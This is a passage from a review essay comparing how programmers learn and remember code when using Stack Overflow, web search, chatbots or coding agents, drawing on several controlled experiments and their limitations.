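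Matches appeared in 200,672 apps, or 15.4%, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The classifier rated a much smaller share of the snippets on Stack Overflow, about 30%, as insecure.

Most of the result comes from a single snippet, which switches off the certificate check and appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps studied. Most of the matches were also with code in questions, not answers. People often post code they already have when they ask a question, so the code in both the questions and the apps may have come from somewhere else. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully prove that the code came from Stack Overflow. The study is good evidence that a dangerous shortcut spread very widely, but weaker evidence of where developers found it.

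Readers of the site had posted security warnings under some of these snippets, including the most common snippet. Snippets with warnings turned up in more apps than snippets without them. Developers may have missed the warnings or ignored them, but popular code would also attract both more copying and more warnings, and some developers may have copied a snippet before anyone had objected to it. Votes were no better as a guide, since insecure answers with a warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one.

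### The missing test of learning

None of these researchers tested what people could later do without help. Direct tests of what programmers retained after using Stack Overflow are very hard to find, even though the site was part of everyday work for well over a decade.

Baltes and Diehl came closest to testing memory when they asked 74 people whose GitHub projects contained one of the traced snippets whether the code had come from Stack Overflow. Forty-three said yes, 11 didn't know and 20 said no, including seven who said they had written it themselves. The researchers checked the 20 denials and thought that eight were probably false matches, while the other 12 looked like copies. Some of those 12 people may have forgotten the source, and others may not have wanted to admit it. Even people who forget where they found a piece of code can still know how it works.

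The older studies show a wide gap between the best and worst uses of the site. One developer in Wu and colleagues' sample needed code to generate unique identifiers. The accepted answer had 1,290 votes, but the developer used one with 37. It was simpler and faster, and its author had posted speed tests, though it didn't follow the official standard. The developer had probably compared the answers and decided what the program needed. At the other extreme, a participant in Acar and colleagues' experiment said of a snippet, "I know this is a very bad idea", and used it anyway. Programmers who compared answers have more to lose by moving to an AI assistant than those who pasted any code that ran.

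Participants in that experiment visited 41 relevant Stack Overflow pages. Ten contained only insecure code, and on seven of those ten, nobody discussed the security risk. Someone who read every answer and comment on those seven pages would have found no warning, although an engineer who already understood certificates might have spotted the problem.

Acar and colleagues assigned people to different sources and gave them identical tasks, so they could have measured learning by adding a follow-up test. If they had brought everyone back a week later to solve a similar certificate problem without books or web pages, they could have seen whether the documentation group still understood the concept and whether the Stack Overflow group could repeat what it had pasted. Some later experiments on AI assistants give one group web search instead, and those groups are more useful for answering this question.

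## Experiments that compare AI assistants with web search

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave some students ChatGPT and others Google, then measured what each group remembered, a follow-up test that the older research on Stack Overflow lacked. The students with ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less about it. They also finished in about two-thirds of the time, so it is hard to tell whether using Google taught students more or just kept them working on the problems for longer.

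### The University of New South Wales experiment

The researchers recruited 59 first-year computer science students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Most had been programming for two years or less. The researchers split the students into two groups at random, while keeping the balance of men and women about the same in both. The students had 30 minutes to solve three increasingly difficult problems in C, the language of their introductory course. Each problem was a short program with an unfinished function, and automated tests marked the student's function out of five.

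The screen showed the problem on one half and, on the other, either ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 or Google with all its AI features switched off. Both groups could copy anything from the problem into their tool, including the full instructions and the starter code. The researchers blocked the major AI sites for the Google group, and the ChatGPT group had no search engine.

Straight afterwards, the students answered ten open questions without access to their code. Some covered general programming concepts, and others covered details of the solutions, such as how the code handled unusual inputs. The students answered the same questions again online 48 hours later. Three markers scored each answer without knowing which tool the student had used. The analysis excluded four students, leaving 29 who had used ChatGPT and 26 who had used Google.

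| Measure | ChatGPT | Google | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code score | 89% | 69% | 1.24, favouring ChatGPT |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | 0.71, favouring Google |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 0.77, favouring Google |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% | 1.05, higher with Google |

The first gap in recall is 12 percentage points, or about 2.4 marks out of 20. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen Google user would outscore a randomly chosen ChatGPT user about 69% of the time. But the sample is small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for g of about 0.16 to 1.26, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

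Both groups forgot very little over the next 48 hours, and the difference in how much they forgot could have been due to chance. The gap therefore arose during the session. But both groups had practised recalling the material in the first quiz, and they knew a follow-up was coming. They might have forgotten more, or at different rates, without that practice or over several months.

In one question, the researchers asked students to write out a line of code from their own submission. Straight afterwards, 85% of the Google group and 48% of the ChatGPT group could do so accurately. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%, and 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the 26 Google users. The gap is large, but the researchers didn't test it statistically. It is also partly expected, because students who accepted ChatGPT's solution had never composed the lines.

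After each problem, students rated their mental effort from 1 to 9. Both groups rated the first problem about 2.9 on average. By the third, the average was about 5.2 in the Google group and 4.0 in the ChatGPT group, although both groups recognised that the problems were getting harder. Bergh and Vassar infer that the ChatGPT users handed the extra work to ChatGPT. The difference in effort was only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Pupil size and heart rate showed no clear difference, but much of the heart data was unusable.

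According to cognitive load theory, students can benefit from saving effort if they put that effort into understanding the problem. If most of the ChatGPT users had done that, they should have remembered at least as much as the Google users, but on average they remembered less.

The students' sense of ownership followed the same pattern. Half the Google group said they were the sole developer of their code, compared with two of the 29 ChatGPT users. Eleven of the ChatGPT users said ChatGPT was an equal partner or the main developer. Bergh and Vassar treat this as another sign that the ChatGPT users were less engaged, rather than as a separate effect.

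### How the students used each tool

In the ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution ChatGPT gave them. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The researchers noticed this unplanned split during the study and don't report separate recall scores for the two subgroups.

The average of 41% doesn't show how much of the harm came from delegation. If the 14 students who wrote their own code remembered as much as the Google group, at 53%, then the 15 who delegated must have averaged about 30%, and all the harm came from delegation. But both kinds of users may have averaged 41%, in which case having ChatGPT at hand reduced recall however students used it.

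Separate scores would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT. Bergh and Vassar suggest that researchers running future experiments should tell students how to use the assistant.

One student did try to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation became repetitive and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second problem. The analysis excluded this student because it covered only those who had attempted all three problems. The results therefore give little idea of how much students learn when they ask an assistant mainly for hints and explanations, the use that theories of learning favour.

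The Google group was mixed too, because students didn't have to search. The researchers don't report how many did, but since half the group claimed sole authorship, many probably took little from the web. The comparison condition was therefore somewhere between web search and no help. This matters because students who solve a problem alone get the full benefit of producing the answer themselves, while an engineer who meets an unfamiliar encoding error usually has to look something up.

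Students in the Google group were also unlikely to find code they could paste in unchanged, because each problem asked for a function with its own inputs and requirements. The experiment is therefore evidence that ChatGPT users remember less than people who mostly write their own code, but weaker evidence that they remember less than people who paste from Stack Overflow.

Two students in the Google group treated the search engine like a chatbot, got few useful results and never reached the third problem. The analysis also excluded them. Bergh and Vassar suspect that the two students had come to rely on AI or had never learned to search without it. Students in 2026 may well be worse at web search than the junior engineers who used Stack Overflow every day. If so, those engineers might have written better code with Google than this group did.

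### The difference in time

The ChatGPT users spent much less time on the harder problems:

| Problem | ChatGPT, average minutes | Google, average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Second | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Third | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Total | 16.4 | 24.1 |

Dividing the first recall score by the minutes worked gives about 2.5 percentage points a minute with ChatGPT (41 / 16.4) and 2.2 with Google (53 / 24.1). By this measure, the ChatGPT users learned at least as fast as the Google users but stopped sooner.

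But this sum is only suggestive. The quiz included general programming questions, and the students hadn't taken a test beforehand, so part of each score reflects what they already knew. If b is the score they would have got without doing the problems, the rates of learning are

ChatGPT: (41 − b) / 16.4

Google: (53 − b) / 24.1

The two groups learned at the same rate if the students would have scored about 15% (three marks out of 20) anyway. If they would have scored 20%, the Google group learned slightly faster, at 1.37 points a minute compared with 1.28. First-year students who had just taken a course in C could easily have known enough to score 20%.

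People also don't learn at a constant rate. Students may learn most of what they later remember while working out what a function has to do, and much less while looking for a missing bracket at the end. If so, the group that stops earlier will have learned more per minute, even if its tool is no better for learning.

Bergh and Vassar deliberately did not adjust their statistical comparison for the time students spent, because the tool itself affects how long students take. For example, 24 minutes is an ordinary time for the Google group but a long one for the ChatGPT group, so a ChatGPT user who took that long may have been struggling or unusually careful. Matching students by time would pair different kinds of people and undo much of the benefit of random assignment.

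Adjusting for time would also change which effect is estimated. The researchers wanted to know the total effect of giving students ChatGPT, including any effect of finishing sooner, but the adjustment would try to isolate whatever effect remained once time was equal. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of spending longer on a problem from that of thinking about it more deeply.

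A new trial could separate the effect of time spent from the effect of how people work by giving everyone the same amount of time. Participants might work on the same three problems for 25 minutes, and those who finish early would spend the rest of the time testing their code or explaining how it works. If both groups then remembered the same amount, the ChatGPT users would have remembered less before because they stopped too soon. If the gap remained, the Google users' way of working would probably teach more per minute.

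In a version of the experiment closer to an office job, where engineers who finish early usually get another ticket, students would work for a fixed period and receive new problems as they finished. The test would cover every problem they could have reached. ChatGPT users might remember less about each problem but more in total. The toy model of learning as tasks multiplied by reasoning allows for this, but Bergh and Vassar's students all had the same three problems, so their results can't show whether it happens.

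The existing data would allow a rough check that compares the two groups only on quiz questions about the first problem. Both groups spent about four minutes on that problem, so average time would be roughly constant. The check would be weak because there can't be many such questions and the first problem was the easiest.

Even an equal-time trial wouldn't show how well the quiz measures engineering skill. Students had to remember problems they had just solved, but they didn't have to debug unfamiliar code or apply an idea to a new problem. An experiment in which developers worked with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, is closer to what engineers do on the job.

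### Depth of learning outside programming

Web search also did better in much larger experiments on everyday topics. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes the design that most of them shared. Participants used either Google or a chatbot for as long as they liked to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend.

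The people who used a chatbot felt that they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. Other people read the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used. They found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it.

One possible explanation is that a web search turns up more varied information. To test this, the researchers had 1,979 participants type one query and gave them all the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Those who read the summary still gave poorer advice. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others saw its AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. Those who saw the AI Overview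 again gave poorer advice.

The researchers also tested a chatbot that gave live web links with its answers. Melumad reports that once participants had a summary, they had little motivation to read the original sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary Google search. Many engineers may likewise not read the sources that an AI assistant cites.

These experiments also have the time problem. Hedrih notes that the people who used summaries spent less time learning. Giving everyone the same facts rules out better information as the explanation for the web users' results, but the web users may still have spent longer on those facts.

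Advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who doesn't care much about a topic may know more than their two bland sentences of advice show, and the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People's reports of their own learning can also mislead. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but did worse on tests than a group that used traditional study methods. In another experiment it describes, people doing online research reported less mental load with ChatGPT than with a search engine, and appeared to go into less depth.

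How far this applies to programming depends on what the engineer is looking for. An engineer who has forgotten the name of an argument doesn't have to combine information from several pages, as someone who wants to give good gardening advice does, and can run the code to check the answer. Melumad thinks AI is fine for quick factual questions but less helpful to people who want deep knowledge of a subject. In most of the search sessions that Brandt and colleagues classified, programmers were looking for reminders, so the findings on depth matter mainly for the minority in which they were trying to learn something new.

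Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Easy Come, Easy Go?* that people learn best from searching when it makes them process the information actively, and that a chatbot's instant answers trade some depth of processing for efficiency. But an engineer who copies code from the top search result does little more processing than one who copies it from a chatbot.

Engineers can also use both tools. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes hybrid search, in which a student asks an AI to clarify the problem or suggest search terms and then uses a search engine to check facts and revise the answer. The engineer with the encoding error might ask an assistant what the message means and then read the pandas documentation on encodings. Bergh and Vassar's students couldn't do this because they had only one of the tools.

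### Early comparisons of answers and finished code

Other researchers compared the answers from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow, or the code people produced with them, but did not measure learning. They tested 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so the error rates they reported are out of date.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, gave 23 students ChatGPT and 21 students Stack Overflow. Each student had up to an hour for one of six tasks. On algorithm-writing tasks, the ChatGPT users averaged 38.7 out of 100 and the Stack Overflow users 5.0. On a task that required an unfamiliar library, the scores were 56.2 and 27.4. The Stack Overflow users did better at debugging, scoring 84.2 to the ChatGPT users' 65.9.

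With only three to five people using each tool on each task, one person could change the result. On one of the two debugging tasks, one of the four ChatGPT users scored zero, while the other three averaged 93, slightly above the 90 that each Stack Overflow user scored. The Stack Overflow users also couldn't search the rest of the web, and some complained that the site didn't have enough relevant answers. The experiment shows that a chatbot could already be much more useful for a task when nobody had asked quite the same question before, but it is too small to show that Stack Overflow was better for debugging.

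*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. The study used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The error rate was 45% for popular questions and 58% for unpopular ones. Beginners tend to ask common questions, so they may have seen fewer errors than the overall figure suggests, though they were probably less able to spot them.

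The researchers then asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to judge pairs of answers without telling them which came from ChatGPT. The participants could run code and look things up, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. They still overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and they preferred its answers 35% of the time, partly because these were thorough and well written. The study is tiny, but it shows how a well-written answer could teach someone something false.

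Code from Stack Overflow and ChatGPT was about equally insecure in one comparison. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared 108 pieces of Java code from Stack Overflow with 108 that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote in answer to the same questions. A program that scans code for known weaknesses found 302 in the Stack Overflow code and 248 in ChatGPT's. The totals differed significantly, but the number of weaknesses per piece of code did not. The scanner found at least one weakness in 83 of the Stack Overflow pieces and 87 of ChatGPT's.

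The mistakes differed somewhat. ChatGPT more often wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, while only the Stack Overflow code misused random number generators in one particular way. Hamer and colleagues chose questions about security, so ordinary code would probably contain fewer weaknesses. Acar and colleagues had already found that programmers using Stack Overflow often wrote insecure code, and someone who pasted code without checking it would have gained little by switching to GPT-3.5.

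Newer models make far fewer mistakes on routine code. GPT-4.5 could solve all of Bergh and Vassar's introductory problems when given the full instructions and starter code. When students with ChatGPT lost marks, it was often because they hadn't pasted in everything it needed. Today's coding agents can read the relevant files themselves, so this mistake should be less common.

Better answers have mixed effects on learning. On the algorithm tasks in Liu and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT users got a program running sooner but then needed longer to make it pass a test. In the survey afterwards, users commonly complained that they had to understand ChatGPT's code to improve it. This was a nuisance, but it was also practice in reading and debugging. Engineers can skip that practice when the first answer works, though those who ask why the code works are now much more likely to get a correct explanation.

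## Experiments with developers on unfamiliar code

Junior engineers often have to use an unfamiliar library to finish a ticket the same day. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recreated this situation with 52 programmers and Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. The half with an AI assistant scored clearly lower on a quiz straight afterwards. Both groups worked for nearly the same time, whereas the ChatGPT users in the University of New South Wales experiment stopped much sooner, which might explain their weaker recall.

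### What the programmers had to learn

Trio is a library for asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. An ordinary program that requests three web pages, each taking two seconds to arrive, needs about six seconds to get them all. An asynchronous program sends the second and third requests while it waits for the first, so it has all three pages after about two seconds.

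In Python, programmers mark such a function with `async def`. Calling the function doesn't run it. The call only creates an object called a coroutine, which holds the work to be done, and the keyword `await` then runs it. One step in the experiment was to wait 2.1 seconds and print a greeting. A beginner might write:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
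```

The word `await` is missing before `trio.sleep`, so the greeting appears at once, along with the warning "coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited". The warning means little to someone who doesn't know what a coroutine is. Coroutines also explain another error that participants met. Trio needs the function `delayed_hello` itself, and it stops with a `TypeError` if the programmer writes `delayed_hello()`, because the brackets call the function and produce a coroutine.

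Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The instructions included starter code, a short explanation of the concepts and some examples, much like a self-guided tutorial for a new employee.

The assistant was a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had access to the participant's code and could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. All participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers asked them to work as fast as they could. The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Nobody could use AI during it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can easily correct syntax errors with a search or an AI query.

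Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers. But according to the paper, 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Those years include study and hobbies, so some of the 29 may have been new to paid work. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about programmers learning an unfamiliar tool than about people in their first job.

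### What the control group could consult

Both groups had the written instructions and web search, but only one had the assistant, so in principle the experiment compares AI with web search. Shen and Tamkin logged searches when they watched the screen recordings, but they don't report how often the control group searched. The instructions contained enough to complete the tasks, so some participants may not have searched at all.

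The control group would have found less help than usual on Stack Overflow. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio partly because it is less well known than asyncio, Python's built-in library for the same purpose, judging by the number of Stack Overflow questions about each. The control group probably learned mostly by reading a short tutorial, trying things and fixing what broke, which is closer to how careful engineers worked before AI than to pasting the top answer.

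The researchers struggled to keep the control group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% used it against the rules, and in the second, about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. In experiments without such checks, some of the "no AI" group may be using AI too, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

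### Scores and times

| Measure | AI assistant | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Median number of errors met | 1 | 3 |

The difference in quiz scores has an effect size of d = 0.738 (p = 0.01), so a random member of the control group would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. As in Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 1.30.

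Both the paper and Anthropic's summary call this a 17% difference, meaning the 17 percentage points between 50% and 67%. In relative terms, the AI users scored about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 quiz points out of 27, but a gap of 17 percentage points would be 4.6. The 4.15 figure equals 15.4 percentage points, which fits the paper's chart, where the control group averages about 65%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to matter much.

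The two-minute difference in time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The true difference may be larger, because four people in the control group hadn't finished when their 35 minutes ran out, but both groups worked for a similar time on average. Dividing quiz scores by minutes worked gives 2.2 percentage points a minute with AI and 2.6 without, using the lower figure of 65% for the control group. Subtracting what people would have known anyway makes the comparison worse for AI. Stopping sooner therefore doesn't explain the AI group's lower scores.

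About three-quarters of participants had already used asyncio, which also uses coroutines and `await`. On a five-question test of asynchronous programming before the experiment, six people in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks, so the control group may have had a slight head start. The paper doesn't adjust for scores on that test. It does adjust for speed on a warm-up exercise, which hardly changes the effect.

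### Errors and debugging

The gap in quiz scores was biggest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group had to fix more errors. Twelve people completed both tasks without getting any errors, and only two were in the control group. The control group also got many more Trio-specific errors, such as the missing `await`, and the quiz tested the concepts behind them.

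People may learn to debug by solving their own errors. This is plausible because a programmer puzzling over a "never awaited" warning has to guess what a coroutine is and test that guess. It also resembles the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves. But the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, not exposure to errors, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The control group spent more time actively writing code and may have read the instructions more closely. One AI user admitted to getting "lazy" and skimming the introduction to Trio.

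A direct test would give everyone the same broken program and randomly assign them either to find the fault themselves or to see the correction immediately. If the first group did better on new bugs a week later, that would support the hypothesis. The result could also depend on how long people were stuck, because someone who spends an hour looking for a missing bracket learns nothing about coroutines in that time.

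### Six ways of using the assistant

The AI users didn't all work in the same way. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write all the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 22 | 35% |
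| Repeated AI debugging | 4 | Had the assistant find or check for errors again and again | 31 | 24% |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 | 68% |
| Questions about concepts | 7 | Asked only about ideas, wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves | 22 | 65% |
| Generation, then questions | 2 | Took generated code, then asked about it until they understood it | 24 | 86% |

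Weighted by the size of each pattern, scores averaged about 33% for the 12 people in the first three patterns and about 69% for the 12 in the last three, which is roughly the same as the control group. The AI group's average of 50% therefore combines two very different halves, and very few people in the group may have scored close to it.

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts were faster than everyone except the delegators. They ran into many errors and fixed them without the assistant. They scored about as well as the control group and took slightly less time. People who left debugging to the assistant took the longest and learned the least, which fits the hypothesis about errors.

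But these patterns can't show what caused the scores, because participants chose how to work. Someone who already understands asyncio can ask a precise question about concepts, while someone who is lost may only be able to paste in the error message. In that case, poor understanding would cause the repeated AI debugging rather than result from it. Shen and Tamkin also formed the groups after the experiment, and Anthropic's summary says the groupings don't establish a causal link.

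The groups are also tiny. An effect size of 0.738 for a gap of 4.15 points implies that individual scores typically differed from their group's average by about 5.6 points, or 21% of the quiz. With that much spread, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way for the average of four people, and roughly 29 for the average of two. The 86% could mean that asking questions about generated code works very well, or that two good programmers happened to work that way. Trials that assign people a way of using AI are a better test of this.

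The recordings also allow a small check on whether typing out code helps developers learn. Nine AI users pasted the generated code, nine retyped it by hand, and the rest mixed the two or wrote most of their own. Those who pasted finished fastest. Those who retyped took about as long as the control group and scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted. This comparison isn't randomized either, but it doesn't support the old advice to type out code from Stack Overflow instead of copying it.

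### Objections to the experiment

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, disputes the claim that AI saved little time. He notes that many participants retyped the AI's code, and calculates that without them the AI users were 25% faster. Excluding them breaks the random assignment, since people who paste may be quicker anyway. Still, he is probably right that the experiment understates the time AI can save. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were significantly faster, partly because the control group got stuck on basic Python syntax. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints, which removed a task that AI is good at. But AI also reduced learning more in the pilot than in the main experiment, with the AI users scoring much worse on the quiz (d = 1.7).

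Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may make up for this by doing more tasks. An engineer who learns 75% as much from each task breaks even by doing a third more of them. The average quiz scores, 50% with AI and 67% without, happen to have about the same ratio. The delegators, who scored 39%, would need to do about 1.7 times as many tasks, but finishing in 19.5 minutes instead of 25 leaves time for only about 1.3 times as many. A modern agent could easily be fast enough to close that gap, but the engineer might also learn less from each task. Goedecke doesn't know whether the extra volume is enough, and suggests that engineers may one day need to set aside a fifth of their time to study their own code.

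He also thinks GPT-4o was an odd choice, because much better models existed. This hardly matters for the delegators, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. A better model might have helped the people who got stuck repeatedly debugging with AI, though possibly by fixing their errors without teaching them anything. The form of the tool seems more important. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because they would no longer have to think about what to ask.

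sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* concentrates on the quiz. People took it minutes after the tasks, so it may say little about what they would know a week later or whether they could use Trio in a real project. This is a serious limitation, and Shen and Tamkin acknowledge it. The best reply comes from New South Wales, where a similar gap was still there after 48 hours. No one has shown, however, that a high score on this quiz predicts better work on a new Trio program.

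Another criticism in the review is that the paper doesn't identify the interview platform or give the assistant's full instructions, which makes the experiment difficult to repeat exactly. The paper's table of participants also adds up to 27 AI users and 25 controls, instead of 26 and 26. However, Shen and Tamkin registered their plan and marking scheme in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. They also published their notes on the recordings.

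Other points in the review are weaker. It suggests that the least experienced programmers became much faster with AI without learning less, but that group had only four people, split between the two conditions. It also says the researchers didn't ask about experience with AI assistants, whereas the paper says they had participants rate their own experience, though they didn't test anyone's skill at prompting. Differences in that skill could help explain the six patterns, but they are less of a problem for the main comparison, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random.

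Anthropic sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship that the company runs. The unfavourable result is somewhat reassuring, because one might expect such a company to play down harm to learning. But according to the review, the assistant ran on a competitor's model, and Anthropic's summary recommends "learning modes" such as the one in its own product. These interests are a good reason to look for similar results from researchers elsewhere.

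### Understanding one's own code

The clearest comparison with ordinary web use is in *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026). They recruited 90 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland and excluded 21, leaving 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, in random order. For the task without AI, they could use anything else online, including Stack Overflow. Because everyone worked both ways, differences in ability between people mostly cancel out.

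The tasks took up to 75 minutes and included building a gift-list program and adding features to the game Snake. An OpenAI model then wrote questions about each person's own code, such as where the code performed a given step or why the person had chosen an approach. The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless, and marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. Participants could look at their code while answering, but had no other help.

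The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjustment for the task, the person and other factors, the drop in correct answers was about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11. So many people got every question right without AI that the test may have been too easy to show the full difference.

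These figures are much less alarming than those for Trio. The AI users understood a slightly smaller share of a much larger program. Multiplying the medians gives a crude estimate of how much of the task people both finished and understood, about 74% with AI (84 × 0.875) and 35% without. The questions covered only parts of each program, though, and understanding code on the screen is easier than remembering it or using the same ideas elsewhere.

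Scores fell furthest where AI helped most with the task. Twelve master's students had to write a set of automated tests from scratch. Those who used AI typically finished everything but answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who worked without it. Undergraduates' scores barely differed (82% with AI and 85% without), perhaps because both tasks set at one of their two universities left students few choices to be asked about.

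Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested debugging more directly. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, each wrote one short Java method with a chat assistant and another using the web but no AI. The researchers then secretly planted four bugs in each method and asked the participants to find them without help. Participants also searched for five bugs in code they had never seen.

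| Code | Share of bugs found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People clearly knew code they had written with AI better than a stranger's code, but not as well as code they had written without it. They missed about one more bug for every three methods than in code written without AI, and their search took 30 seconds longer. Using AI had saved them about ten minutes of writing, so it would take about twenty such searches to use up the time saved. However, the harm from one missed bug in a payment system could far outweigh those ten minutes.

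Five participants said they knew where to look for the planted bugs because of mistakes they had made while programming, which is some support for the idea that fixing one's own errors builds debugging skill. But participants also found bugs by remembering the original code, which would not help them debug a different program. They attributed 59% of the bugs they found in code they had written themselves to memory, compared with 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code.

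Some experiments find no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people in which understanding was about the same with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers working on an existing codebase completed more of the work with GitHub Copilot than without it, but understood the code no better. One participant's program passed all 13 tests, but they scored only 5 out of 13 for comprehension. The experiment had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

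### When an agent edits the files

Most juniors in late 2026 can use an agent, but none of the experiments above tested one on its own. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, analysed 54 computer science students who built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. They compare using the chatbot to adapting code from Stack Overflow, though the chatbot never supplied a whole solution to paste.

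The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But when they had to answer questions about their program without looking at it, they averaged about 67%, against 84% for the chatbot users. The gap was widest when students had to pick which of two snippets that did the same job came from their own program. Chatbot users got 96% of these right and agent users 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Agent users were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for. They were just as good at predicting how the game would change if someone altered a line, so they still had some understanding of how it worked.

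Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. They had also scored higher on an earlier test of web programming, so their prior knowledge may explain the difference. The same problem applies to the six patterns in the Trio experiment.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add new features to their own game, this time with only the limited chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. Thanks to the agent, its users had a more complete program to build on, which raised their results by about 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. If that is right, an engineer can rely on an agent for some time before weak understanding shows up in finished work, particularly in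 a program this small.

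## Experiments with students, and what changes their results

Trials outside professional software work have had mixed results on whether AI assistance helps people learn. Undergraduates who could use ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic knew more about it a week later than those who couldn't, while adults who practised fractions with an assistant did worse once it was taken away. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the practice the assistant did for people. Some researchers have tried to change that amount by altering the kind of help people get or how easily they can get it.

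### Trials that found a gain or no loss

The main evidence of a gain is in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned the students to use either ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or Google search. All the students got the same kind of short introductory text on their topic.

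Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without help. The students without AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later, on ten new questions, the students without AI averaged 49.5%, and the others still scored 5.1 points higher. These differences are small in absolute terms, about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If the whole effect came from them, they gained about 10 points on the first test.

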